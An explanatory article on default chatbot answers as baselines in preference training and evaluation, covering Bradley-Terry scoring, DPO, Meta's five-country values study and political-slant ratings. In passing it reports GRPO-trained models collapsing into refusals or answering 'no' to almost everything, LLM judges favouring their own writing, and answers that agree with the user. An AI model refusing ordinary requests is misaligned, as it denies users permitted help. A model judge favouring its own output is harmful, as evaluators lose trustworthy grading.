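# The default model answer as the neutral baseline in preference comparisons

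## How preference comparisons work, and what a default answer is

Preference comparison is a method for training and ranking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person or a second model reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best. Developers use thousands of these picks to adjust how a model behaves, and researchers use them to rank models. One of the answers is often a default answer, which is what a model replies when it gets only the user's prompt, with no instruction about persona, values or style. Researchers commonly treat the default as a neutral baseline, like the inactive placebo in a drug trial, even though a default answer always gives some advice in some tone.

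Suppose a user writes, "My sister wants to borrow money again. What should I do?" A chatbot with no further instructions might give a default answer in the form of a bulleted list, advising the user to work out what they can afford, set clear boundaries and remember that they can say no. If instructed to put family duty first, the same chatbot might write two warm paragraphs advising the user to lend whatever they can spare without asking when it will be repaid. An annotator, a person who compares or labels answers for a dataset, picks the family-duty answer. The dataset then holds one preference pair: the prompt, the family-duty answer labeled "chosen" and the default answer labeled "rejected".

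It is hard to know what a model should learn from that label, because an annotator could give it for different reasons. The annotator may believe that siblings owe each other help, dislike bullet points, or have found the default cold. More pairs can separate these explanations, but only if the answers' views on family duty vary independently of their tone and format. If family-duty answers are always warm paragraphs and defaults are always lists, even a million labels won't show which explanation is right.

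As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "chosen" means better than the alternatives shown, so the label doesn't indicate whether either answer was good. A model can still learn from the comparison even if every answer shown is wrong.

### From a prompt to a preference pair

To collect preference data, researchers need a prompt, a candidate set of answers, and an annotator to choose between them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes this procedure in unusual detail. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. Each wrote a prompt and saw up to four answers from a pool of 21 models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two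 answers at every later turn. Those two answers were more alike than the opening four, and their ratings were closer together. The size of the difference annotators report therefore depends partly on which models supplied the candidate set.

A slider with "Terrible" at one end carries some information about how good an answer is in itself, but training usually discards it. Developers often turn ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated answer with a random lower one, so ratings of 90 and 85 produce the same kind of pair as ratings of 20 and 15. Similarly, Lambert describes an early Anthropic project in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-level scale, and the researchers then reduced it to a choice of one answer or the other.

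Researchers also use language models in place of human annotators, mostly because they cost less, and call them LLM judges. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one AI label costs under a cent. As a rule of thumb, human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. LLM judges are known to favor their own writing, which can bias the comparison when the judge also wrote the default.

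### SFT, reward models and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before any preference training. A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt without really answering it. In Lambert's example, the raw version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then drifts into internet gambling rules and facts about the calendar. In SFT, developers train the model to imitate example answers, and it learns the question-and-reply format. The model has a default answer in any useful sense only after this step, and that default already reflects whoever wrote the examples.

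Developers train a reward model on preference pairs to give each answer a score. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected answer's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, both relative to a reference model, which is normally the SFT model. Pairs that the chatbot still ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

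In the standard recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both answers in a pair come from the SFT model, which receives only the prompt. Both are therefore default answers, and they differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. An annotator who would have preferred the family-duty answer may never see one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the choices made in building a preference dataset determine which distinctions a reward model can learn. A dataset of only default answers can teach a model which of its usual answers people prefer, but very little about other kinds of answers.

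### Scores without a zero

Reward models and DPO both normally rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and it makes the chance of preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ turns the chance into $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which depends only on the difference $d = r_A - r_B$. This is the logistic function, written $\sigma(d)$. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers fit a reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs, which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

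A third answer about the sister advises a written loan contract. The table gives example scores for all three answers. The middle column adds 5 to every score, and the last column subtracts 1.

| | Original scores | Plus 5 | Minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family-duty answer | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Default answer | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Loan-contract answer | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Chance that family duty beats the default | 73% | 73% | 73% |
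| Chance that the default beats the loan contract | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that family duty beats the loan contract | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The predictions cannot change, because adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. But all three answers look excellent in the middle column, while in the last column the default looks neutral, with a score of zero, and the loan contract looks harmful. The annotators' choices don't support one of these readings over another, because they provide information only about the differences between scores, not about where zero should be.

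*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge to the true ones up to an additive constant, which stays unknown however much data is collected. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) find the same limit in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. If an annotator chooses as the formula assumes, the best possible reward model recovers the logarithm of that annotator's "implicit preference distribution", again up to a constant. They also warn that the method can have trouble when annotators hold different views, as people do about lending to relatives.

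Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves all predictions unchanged. The scores for the sister question could go up by 5 while those for a question about tax go down by 40. The pairs alone therefore cannot establish that the model handled one prompt better than another, even if it scored higher on the first. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero on every prompt. This is a convention, and the zero depends on which answers were in the pool.

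None of this harms ordinary training. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that reward functions which differ only by such shifts lead to the same optimal model, given the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Problems arise when someone treats a score as an absolute measure of quality, or takes "beat the default" to mean "good".

The formula also assumes that one scale fits all the answers. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a comparison (the logarithm of the first answer's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal the difference between the two answers' scores, so the log-odds around any loop of answers must sum to zero. In the example, family duty over the default gives 1, the default over the loan contract gives 1, and the loan contract over family duty gives −2. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a proof that exact scores exist if and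 only if every such loop sums to zero. If annotators preferred family duty to the default, the default to the contract, and the contract to family duty, no set of scores could reproduce their choices.

Data that pass that test can still mislead. Annotators who are not reading closely may fall back on familiar formats or on whichever answer is shorter. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also calls these habits "defaults", in a different sense from the one used here, and shows that Bradley-Terry scores can represent them perfectly. The scores then describe the habit and can reverse the order that careful reading would have given. Default answers are presumably in the format many annotators know best, so a habit of choosing familiar formats may well favour them.

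### The default as the unmarked answer

Linguists call the member of a pair that is treated as the default "unmarked". In the 1930s Nikolai Trubetzkoy described pairs of speech sounds in which one sound carries a "mark" that the other lacks, such as the voicing that *d* has and *t* lacks. Roman Jakobson extended the idea to meaning. Haspelmath (2006), in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, repeats Jakobson's example of two Russian words for a donkey. The marked word, *oslica*, can only mean a female, while the unmarked word, *osël*, can mean either a male donkey or donkeys in general.

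An unmarked word has two readings, as Bybee explains in *Markedness*. On the general reading, the absence of a mark means that the distinction is irrelevant. The singular in "The cow is a domestic animal" is general because the number of cows doesn't matter. On the specific reading, the absence of a mark signals the opposite of the marked member, so the singular in "The cow is in the kitchen" means one cow rather than several.

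Sociologists took up the distinction after the linguist Linda Waugh applied it to social categories in 1982. Brekhus (2024) illustrates it in *Marked and Unmarked* with Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter*, in which the townspeople make Hester Prynne wear an "A" for adulteress. Her neighbours belong to a category too, but they do not have to wear "ML" for "marital loyalist". In *Sociology of the unmarked*, Brekhus (1998) argued that American sociologists gave disproportionate attention to the marked, though the unmarked makes up most of social life.

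A default answer is unmarked in much this way. Researchers will call one reply "the religious answer" and another "the blunt answer", but call the default simply "the response" or "the baseline". The general reading is correct for the instruction, because nobody asked for a persona or a set of values, but it is wrong for the reply itself. The word *osël* can refer to a donkey of either sex, but a reply about the sister cannot leave open whether to treat the loan as a family obligation or as a matter of personal boundaries. A bulleted list about boundaries favors the second reading, however mildly.

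Haspelmath counts twelve senses of "marked" in the linguistic literature, including harder to pronounce, rarer in texts and more complex in form, and argues that linguists should drop the word and name the property they mean. Here, "unmarked" means only that an answer has no label. We would need evidence to say whether an unmarked answer is also common, typical of what people think, or acceptable to most of them.

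The definition of a default answer is also imprecise. Kirk and colleagues told their models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. That is an instruction about style, so the answers in their dataset are close to defaults but not strictly defaults. Companies that run commercial chatbots usually add hidden instructions too. A default is also specific to one version of one model, and the same version may word it differently on the next try.

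### Four jobs for a default answer

A default answer can be one candidate among several. Annotators then judge it on the same terms as the others and may prefer it, as in Meta's five-country study, where a grieving user could get a spiritual reply or a secular one. The alternatives affect what a vote for the default means. If none of them suits an annotator, they may choose the default only because it is the least bad.

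In other datasets the default is always the rejected side of the pair, and nobody has to vote. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that rule. The poem that follows the rule becomes "chosen" and the unconstrained one "rejected", with the request that includes the rule as the prompt. This is a sensible way to teach rule-following, but Lambert also judged the unconstrained poem to be the weaker poem. The pair therefore differs in both quality and obedience to the rule, and the label cannot separate the two.

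When the default is a benchmark's anchor, every other model is compared only with it. With 20 models, including the anchor, this takes 19 comparisons per prompt instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) names Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval as popular benchmarks that use a single anchor to avoid this quadratic growth in comparisons. A model's rank then depends on how often it beats the anchor.

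Finally, the model that produces the default answers can also be the reference model in training, where reinforcement learning or DPO penalizes the new model for moving away from it. This penalty has an effect even if annotators never see the reference model's answers, because it applies whatever they choose.

### The practical case for using it

The default is practical for these jobs partly because it takes only one model call, with no persona to design and no panel to write alternatives. Using it as a shared opponent also reduces the number of human labels needed, which matters when each costs a dollar or more. It is easy to reproduce because an empty instruction has only one wording, whereas two laboratories that each write a "traditional" persona will write different ones. Laboratories reproducing it do need the same model version and sampling settings, and companies retire old versions.

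There is also a technical reason to use a model's own default answers. Preference training tends to work best on "on-policy" data, meaning answers from the model being trained or a close relative of it, and default answers are automatically on-policy. Lambert cites evidence that on-policy data do better than popular datasets that pool answers from many models.

Default answers are also roughly what users get now, since most people ask a question without adding instructions about values or style. A company that wants to know whether a new version of its model improves on the current one should compare it with the current version's default answers, and those do not have to be neutral for that purpose.

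## Meta's five-country study: a default answer placed among three others

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied whether chatbots' default answers cover the range of answers people prefer. They gave 15,000 people a choice between a default answer and three alternatives that expressed particular values.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the national population by age, gender, education and region. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favorite from four short answers to each.

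The default came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The same model wrote the other three answers when instructed to show different perspectives on a value dimension. For 70% of the prompts, this was one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). The researchers picked one answer for each end of the dimension and a third labeled "balanced".

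They chose these dimensions based on an earlier pilot, in which about 200 people in each country judged sample answers and could write their own if none suited them. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences better than the alternatives, which were gender roles and individualism versus collectivism.

### Placing people and models on one chart

A participant scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced answer, and 0 for a traditional or survival answer. Their position on each dimension was the average of these scores. Someone who picked one secular answer, one balanced answer and two traditional ones would score 1.5/4, or 0.375. Zhang and colleagues excluded all choices of the default answer from the main analysis.

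They then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, and let them answer freely. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, compared each model's answer with the balanced answer from the survey and picked the one that was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive. A model scored 1 if GPT-4o picked its answer and 0 if GPT-4o picked the balanced answer.

In every country, people's scores clustered around the middle of the chart and spread into all four quarters. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter. Zhang and colleagues call this an "algorithmic monoculture", meaning that many separate models behave as if they were one.

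### How often people chose the default

Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%. The other three answers averaged 13% each in the US and about 22% each in India.

The default was popular, especially with Americans, even though the models' defaults lean towards one corner of the value chart. An answer can win most votes and still reflect particular values, so these percentages are no evidence that the default is neutral.

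### A near-duplicate in the candidate set

Llama's default usually leaned the same way as one of the curated answers, so participants often had two answers at the secular or self-expression end of a dimension and one at the other. With only the three curated answers, someone who picks at random scores (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5 on average. Adding a default that also counts as 1 raises that average to (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625, even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

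When Zhang and colleagues put the default choices back in, people's scores skewed towards self-expression. They describe the spread between traditional and secular-rational values as still balanced. This is surprising, because if Americans chose the default 61% of the time, it always scored 1 for secular-rational values, and their other choices averaged 0.5, their mean would be about 0.8. Presumably many of the defaults were not clearly secular, and the duplication was mostly on the self-expression side.

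Leaving the default out, as the main analysis does, creates the opposite problem. If 100 people answer one prompt, and 50 want a secular answer, 20 a balanced one and 30 a traditional one, their average is 0.60. Suppose half of the secular group choose the default because it is just as secular as the curated answer. If the researchers drop those 25 choices, the average of the remaining 75 falls to 0.47. Dropping the default evens up the list of answers, but it doesn't record what the people who picked the default would have chosen without it. A cleaner design would hide the default from a random half of the participants and compare the two halves.

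Near-duplicates also cause trouble for the formulas that turn choices into scores. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to a larger candidate set is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the answers on offer. Under this formula, adding an answer never changes the odds between the answers that were already there. Economists call this property "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and their standard counterexample is a commuter who can take a car or a red bus and then gains the option of an identical blue bus.

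Suppose annotators choose between a spiritual and a secular answer to a grieving user, and half prefer each, so the two answers have equal scores. Then a developer adds a default answer that is almost the same as the secular one. Annotators who prefer the spiritual answer have no reason to switch, so it keeps its 50% of the votes and the two secular answers split the rest. But because all three answers have equal scores, the formula predicts a third of the votes for each, which would drop the spiritual answer from 50% to 33%.

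If the developer fits the formula to those votes, the spiritual answer scores 0.69 points (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than either secular one. That implies it would beat a secular answer 67% of the time if only those two were compared, but the true figure is still 50%. Each of the near-duplicate secular answers looks less popular than it would without the other.

The damage extends to preference pairs. An annotator who picks the default in this set also "rejects" the secular answer that resembles it. The two answers express nearly the same values, so a model trained on that pair can learn only about wording.

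### Where the 41% comes from

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions.

This percentage is a share of people's average positions and doesn't measure how often people would like a model's answer. American participants, after all, picked a default 61% of the time. The definition is generous because a person far more secular than any of the models still counts as a match. It is also fragile, since adding a single traditional-leaning model would raise the percentage even if the other 21 stayed the same.

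People and models were also scored differently. A person could get 0.5 on a prompt by choosing the balanced answer. For models, GPT-4o compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the more confident result counted if the two disagreed, so ties were rare. A model whose answers were all slightly more secular than the balanced ones could therefore score close to 1, about the same as people who had chosen an openly secular answer every time.

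The judge matched the researchers' own labels 80–84% of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values and 88–91% on survival versus self-expression. Those checks used the short curated answers, whereas the models could write at length. Zhang and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences between models.

The human scores are noisier than the chart suggests. Of the 20 prompts each participant saw, about 14 used the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, or seven per dimension if they divided evenly. Without the default choices, a typical American has about three choices left on each dimension, and an average of three choices varies widely. If everyone had chosen among the curated answers at random, their scores would still have gathered around 0.5 and spread into all four quarters of the chart. On each dimension, 63% of these random choosers would score 0.5 or more, and 40%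 would do so on both. If the models' corner started at the midpoint, as the description of the results roughly suggests, chance alone would produce almost exactly the published figure. Each model's score averages about 21 prompts per dimension, so the models would cluster more tightly than people anyway.

People may not have chosen at random, but the chart can't separate those with firm, opposing outlooks from those who want a traditional answer to one prompt and a secular answer to the next. The practical point still holds, because a candidate set of only secular answers would fail both groups, and participants picked curated traditional and survival answers about as often as their opposites. But 41% is a poor estimate of how many people share the values in a model's default answers.

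### Did people choose the default for its values?

The researchers prompted Llama differently for the default than for the other answers. For the default, they asked for a short answer of two or three sentences. For the alternatives, they asked for four short answers at once, each with a different perspective on, for example, survival versus self-expression values. Having to work economic security into a reply about the Normans may well make the reply odder than one that only answers the question. People who chose the default could therefore have preferred its values, or just a more direct answer.

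The differences between countries favor the second explanation, or at least count against the first. Scores on the curated answers looked similar in all five countries, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two dimensions do not explain differences between countries on prompts like these. Yet the default's share ranged from 35% to 61%. If people had chosen it for its position on those dimensions, its share should have been about as steady as the scores. Translation may explain some of the range, since Americans read the original English. Careless clicking would also pull a country's share towards 25%. The survey data cannot separate these causes.

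In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence from Community Alignment, a later Meta dataset that also mixes default answers with deliberately varied ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to pick out a few recurring differences between the two answers in each pair, then checked which differences predicted the annotators' choices with answer length held equal. Direct, on-topic answers won 36 percentage points more often. Answers that stressed sustainability won 34 points less often, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. After reading the pairs, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked.

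So an answer can lose votes for bringing up a value where it isn't relevant, even among people who hold that value. A default answer, with no instruction to express anything in particular, presumably avoids this penalty more often. To measure how much its values alone affect people's votes, researchers would have to request every answer in the same way, one at a time, and have people rate relevance separately.

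### The default changes in Hindi

In French, Italian and Portuguese, the 21 models leaned the same way as in English, though less strongly. In Hindi, some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked Llama 3.1 8B to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. Its English version praises accessibility, inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi one emphasizes free access, accuracy and saving time. GPT-4o was about as accurate on the curated Hindi answers as on the English ones, so misreading of Hindi is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

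Survey participants never saw these Hindi defaults. Half of the Indian sample chose to read in English, and those who read in Hindi judged professional translations of English defaults rather than what Llama would have written in reply to a Hindi prompt. The 35% figure is therefore a poor guide to how Hindi speakers would rate the defaults they actually get.

### Training on candidates that all lean one way

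Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this lean limits what a model can learn. They used opening prompts from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They made three versions of the dataset, each with up to four candidate answers per prompt. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B answered each prompt four separate times. The second kept PRISM's original answers from 21 different models. In the third, Llama wrote four answers together after being told to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

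The researchers call this last method negatively-correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. For example, when GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four separate times, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it was told to write four diverse replies, one suggested talking through the task, another working on it for just five minutes, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

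On the survey prompts, a set of four separately sampled answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Negatively correlated sampling raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, had no consistent effect. A higher temperature makes the wording more varied but may not change the values the answers express.

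GPT-4o labeled the training data in place of human annotators. For each run, the researchers assigned it one of the four values, and it chose the candidate that best expressed that value. They then trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using SFT, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. They also tried putting ten chosen answers in the prompt as examples. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's ordinary answers, which served as the baseline. A win rate of 50% means the adaptation made no difference.

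For each value, the table gives the lowest and highest win rates across the six fine-tuning runs (SFT, DPO and GRPO, with two models each).

| Value the model should learn | One model, sampled separately | 21 models | One model, negatively-correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |
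| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |

Zhang and colleagues summarize this as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%. That is fair for traditional and survival values, but 8 of the 24 results with negatively-correlated sampling fall outside that range, five of them for secular-rational values. The original PRISM answers also beat chance on survival values, where all six runs reached at least 60%, with a margin of error of about one point. The researchers describe negatively-correlated sampling as an improvement for every method and value, but there is at least one exception. With ten examples in the prompt, the smaller model won 43% on survival values, against 49% when the examples came from PRISM's 21 models.

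Models trained with GRPO on the ordinary candidates tended to collapse into refusals, or into answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty was stronger in 10 of the 16 GRPO runs on ordinary candidates than in the matching runs with negatively correlated candidates. A stronger penalty would hold win rates down whatever the candidates were, so the GRPO results need to be read with care. DPO is the better comparison, since the researchers didn't adjust its penalty by dataset, and it shows a similar gap.

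Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label the data and to grade the results, which is reasonable for their question even though it looks circular. They wanted to know whether a model could learn a given set of preferences from the candidates available, and GPT-4o's preferences are adequate for testing that even if it sometimes misjudges what counts as traditional. The experiment can't show whether people would like the retrained models, and the researchers say they aren't recommending that anyone deploy a model trained purely for one of these values.

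### Why a model can't learn from a feature that never varies

The failure with ordinary candidates follows from the formula for a preference pair. Split each answer's score into a part $q$ for everything except tradition, and a part $w\,t$, where $t$ is 1 for a traditional answer and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is how much the annotator cares about tradition. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + w\,(t_A - t_B)\big)$$

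If neither answer is traditional, $t_A - t_B$ is zero and $w$ has no effect. An annotator who strongly likes traditional answers ($w = 5$) and one who strongly dislikes them ($w = -5$) would make the same choices, so those choices provide no information about $w$ for training. Movva and colleagues similarly distinguish a dataset's "measurable" preferences, the features that vary within its pairs, from the "expressed" preferences that annotators show.

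The same reasoning explains why negatively-correlated sampling also helped with self-expression, a value the default already has. If all four answers have the same amount of self-expression, a model can't learn from them that people want more.

If coverage were the same on PRISM's prompts as on the survey prompts, about 820 of the 5,463 training prompts would have had a traditional answer among Llama's ordinary candidates, and about 3,280 would have had one with negatively correlated sampling. When GPT-4o rated the best candidates as equal, the researchers picked the "chosen" answer arbitrarily. Many labels in the ordinary dataset may therefore have been noise, which would obscure some of what a model could learn from the useful prompts.

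### Community Alignment

Based on these results, Meta collected a new public dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much annotators disagree about the same answers. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

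Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the candidates. On the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among one default answer and three negatively correlated ones. On later turns, all four were negatively correlated. The "default" is again only close to a true default, because Llama was instructed to keep its answers short while still answering fully. The instruction for the negatively correlated answers doesn't mention length.

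Neither Zhang and colleagues' main results nor those of the later analyses show how often the default wins. These analyses treat the default as one candidate among the rest. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that word count was almost useless for predicting choices in the English part of the data, with an accuracy of 50.8%. If the default does unusually well or badly, its length alone probably isn't the reason.

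A more basic objection is that the "diverse" candidates include only the diversity that one model produces. Even with the new method, 40% of the survey prompts had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival answer. Movva and colleagues found that candidates in Community Alignment differ mostly in topic, such as luxury against budget recommendations, and are fairly consistent in style. PRISM's candidates, which come from 21 models, vary more in tone and in whether the model engages with the prompt at all, so asking one model for diverse values gains some kinds of variation and loses others.

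Agreement with the user is one of the things that hardly varies between answers in Community Alignment. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to score how far each answer agreed with the user's claims. The chosen and rejected answers agreed equally in 70% of pairs, against 40% in an older Anthropic dataset. The chosen answer was more agreeable in 15.8% of pairs and less agreeable in 14.3%. They suggest that the mix of annotators and their instructions helps to explain why the difference between these two figures is so small. But the many ties also leave fewer pairs that could reveal a preference for agreement.

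Eldagla and colleagues report the result that most challenges the dataset's purpose. They selected 200 annotators with a median of 225 pairs each and fitted a shared scoring rule, plus an adjustment for each person. The shared rule predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than an off-the-shelf reward model, but the personal adjustments did not measurably improve the predictions. The method did detect artificial individual preferences that the researchers planted in other test data, though they caution that real preferences could be weaker than the planted ones or take a form that the method misses.

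Movva and colleagues found individual differences in Community Alignment, but by far the largest was about layout. Most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, while an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adapting to each annotator's layout preference improved predictions by at most about 1%. Perhaps people's values affect their choice of chatbot answer less consistently than the five-country chart implies, or perhaps Llama's diverse answers don't differ in the ways that divide people. Researchers could test the second possibility by having people write some of the candidate answers, as participants in Meta's pilot could.

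### Evidence from newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which are several generations old, so their results can't settle whether current models lean the same way. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) provide some more recent evidence in *Whose Norms?*, with a test that included GPT-5.4-mini. In each social situation, the model had to choose between following a local custom and allowing someone's conflicting personal preference, for example when deciding whether to wait for the host before eating at an Indian dinner.

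GPT-5.4-mini and Llama allowed the personal preference most often, which fits the lean towards individual autonomy in the earlier study. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models mostly followed the custom. Training to follow instructions pushed Llama towards personal preference and Mistral towards custom, which suggests that some of a default's values come from choices made after the initial training on text.

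This is only indirect evidence about default answers, because the models picked from two options instead of writing their own answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's answers to survey-style questions often reflect different values from its free replies.

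## Whether readers see the default as neutral: ratings of political slant

Meta's five-country survey recorded which answers people liked, but not whether the default seemed to them to take a side. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans about this. They gave 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them. They made 18 evaluations each, for a total of 180,126.

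Hall explains in *AI's Political Architecture* that raters said whether an answer was slanted and, if so, in which direction. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score for each model. Unlike on a Bradley-Terry scale, a score of zero here has a fixed meaning: readers on average see no slant. Showing answers side by side could still shift that zero a little, since a mildly liberal answer may look more liberal beside a conservative one.

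### What Republicans and Democrats saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans perceived a slant in the answers of all eight companies' models and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Raters saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's.

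The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a leftward slant than the Republicans' ratings. Republicans might rate an answer as left-leaning just because it is to the left of their own views, but Democrats have less reason to describe an answer they agree with as slanted.

The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's answers across all raters were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, even though Republicans saw a slant in both. An average near zero therefore doesn't mean that each party sees the answer as neutral.

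The researchers repeated the test with models available in late summer 2025. All the major models except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning, and Democrats saw a leftward slant in three of the five. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored furthest left, although Musk has often criticized "woke" AI. A developer's stated politics are therefore a poor guide to how readers will see its model's answers.

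### What happened when models were told to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also had people rate answers from models instructed to take a neutral stance. Raters saw less slant in these answers than in the default ones and considered them better, and the drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. If readers had already seen the defaults as neutral, the instruction should have made little difference.

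On the death penalty, an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and left out victims' families and deterrence. Raters saw this answer as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that states remain divided.

Neutral-stance answers also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Some raters may have responded to this cautious tone more than to the arguments. A reward model trained on their choices could then learn to reward cautious phrases instead of fairness.

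Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made a similar comparison with newer models. They took 200 prompts on 20 divisive issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five models gave default answers. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. The 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue. The table gives average approval, measured by agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree").

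| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

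The GPT 5.4 rows for the default and balanced answers give the cleanest comparison, because the same model wrote both. Compared with the default, the balanced answer raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by 0.03. Clearer writing is unlikely to explain the gain among conservatives, since participants praised balanced answers for clarity and conciseness less often than default answers.

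Grok's default had almost equal approval from the two sides, but both sides preferred the balanced answer. For this reason Stray and colleagues don't define neutrality as equal approval alone. They first keep only the answers on the "Pareto frontier", meaning those that no other answer can beat with one side without doing worse with the other. From this set $\mathcal{P}$ they pick the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

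$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

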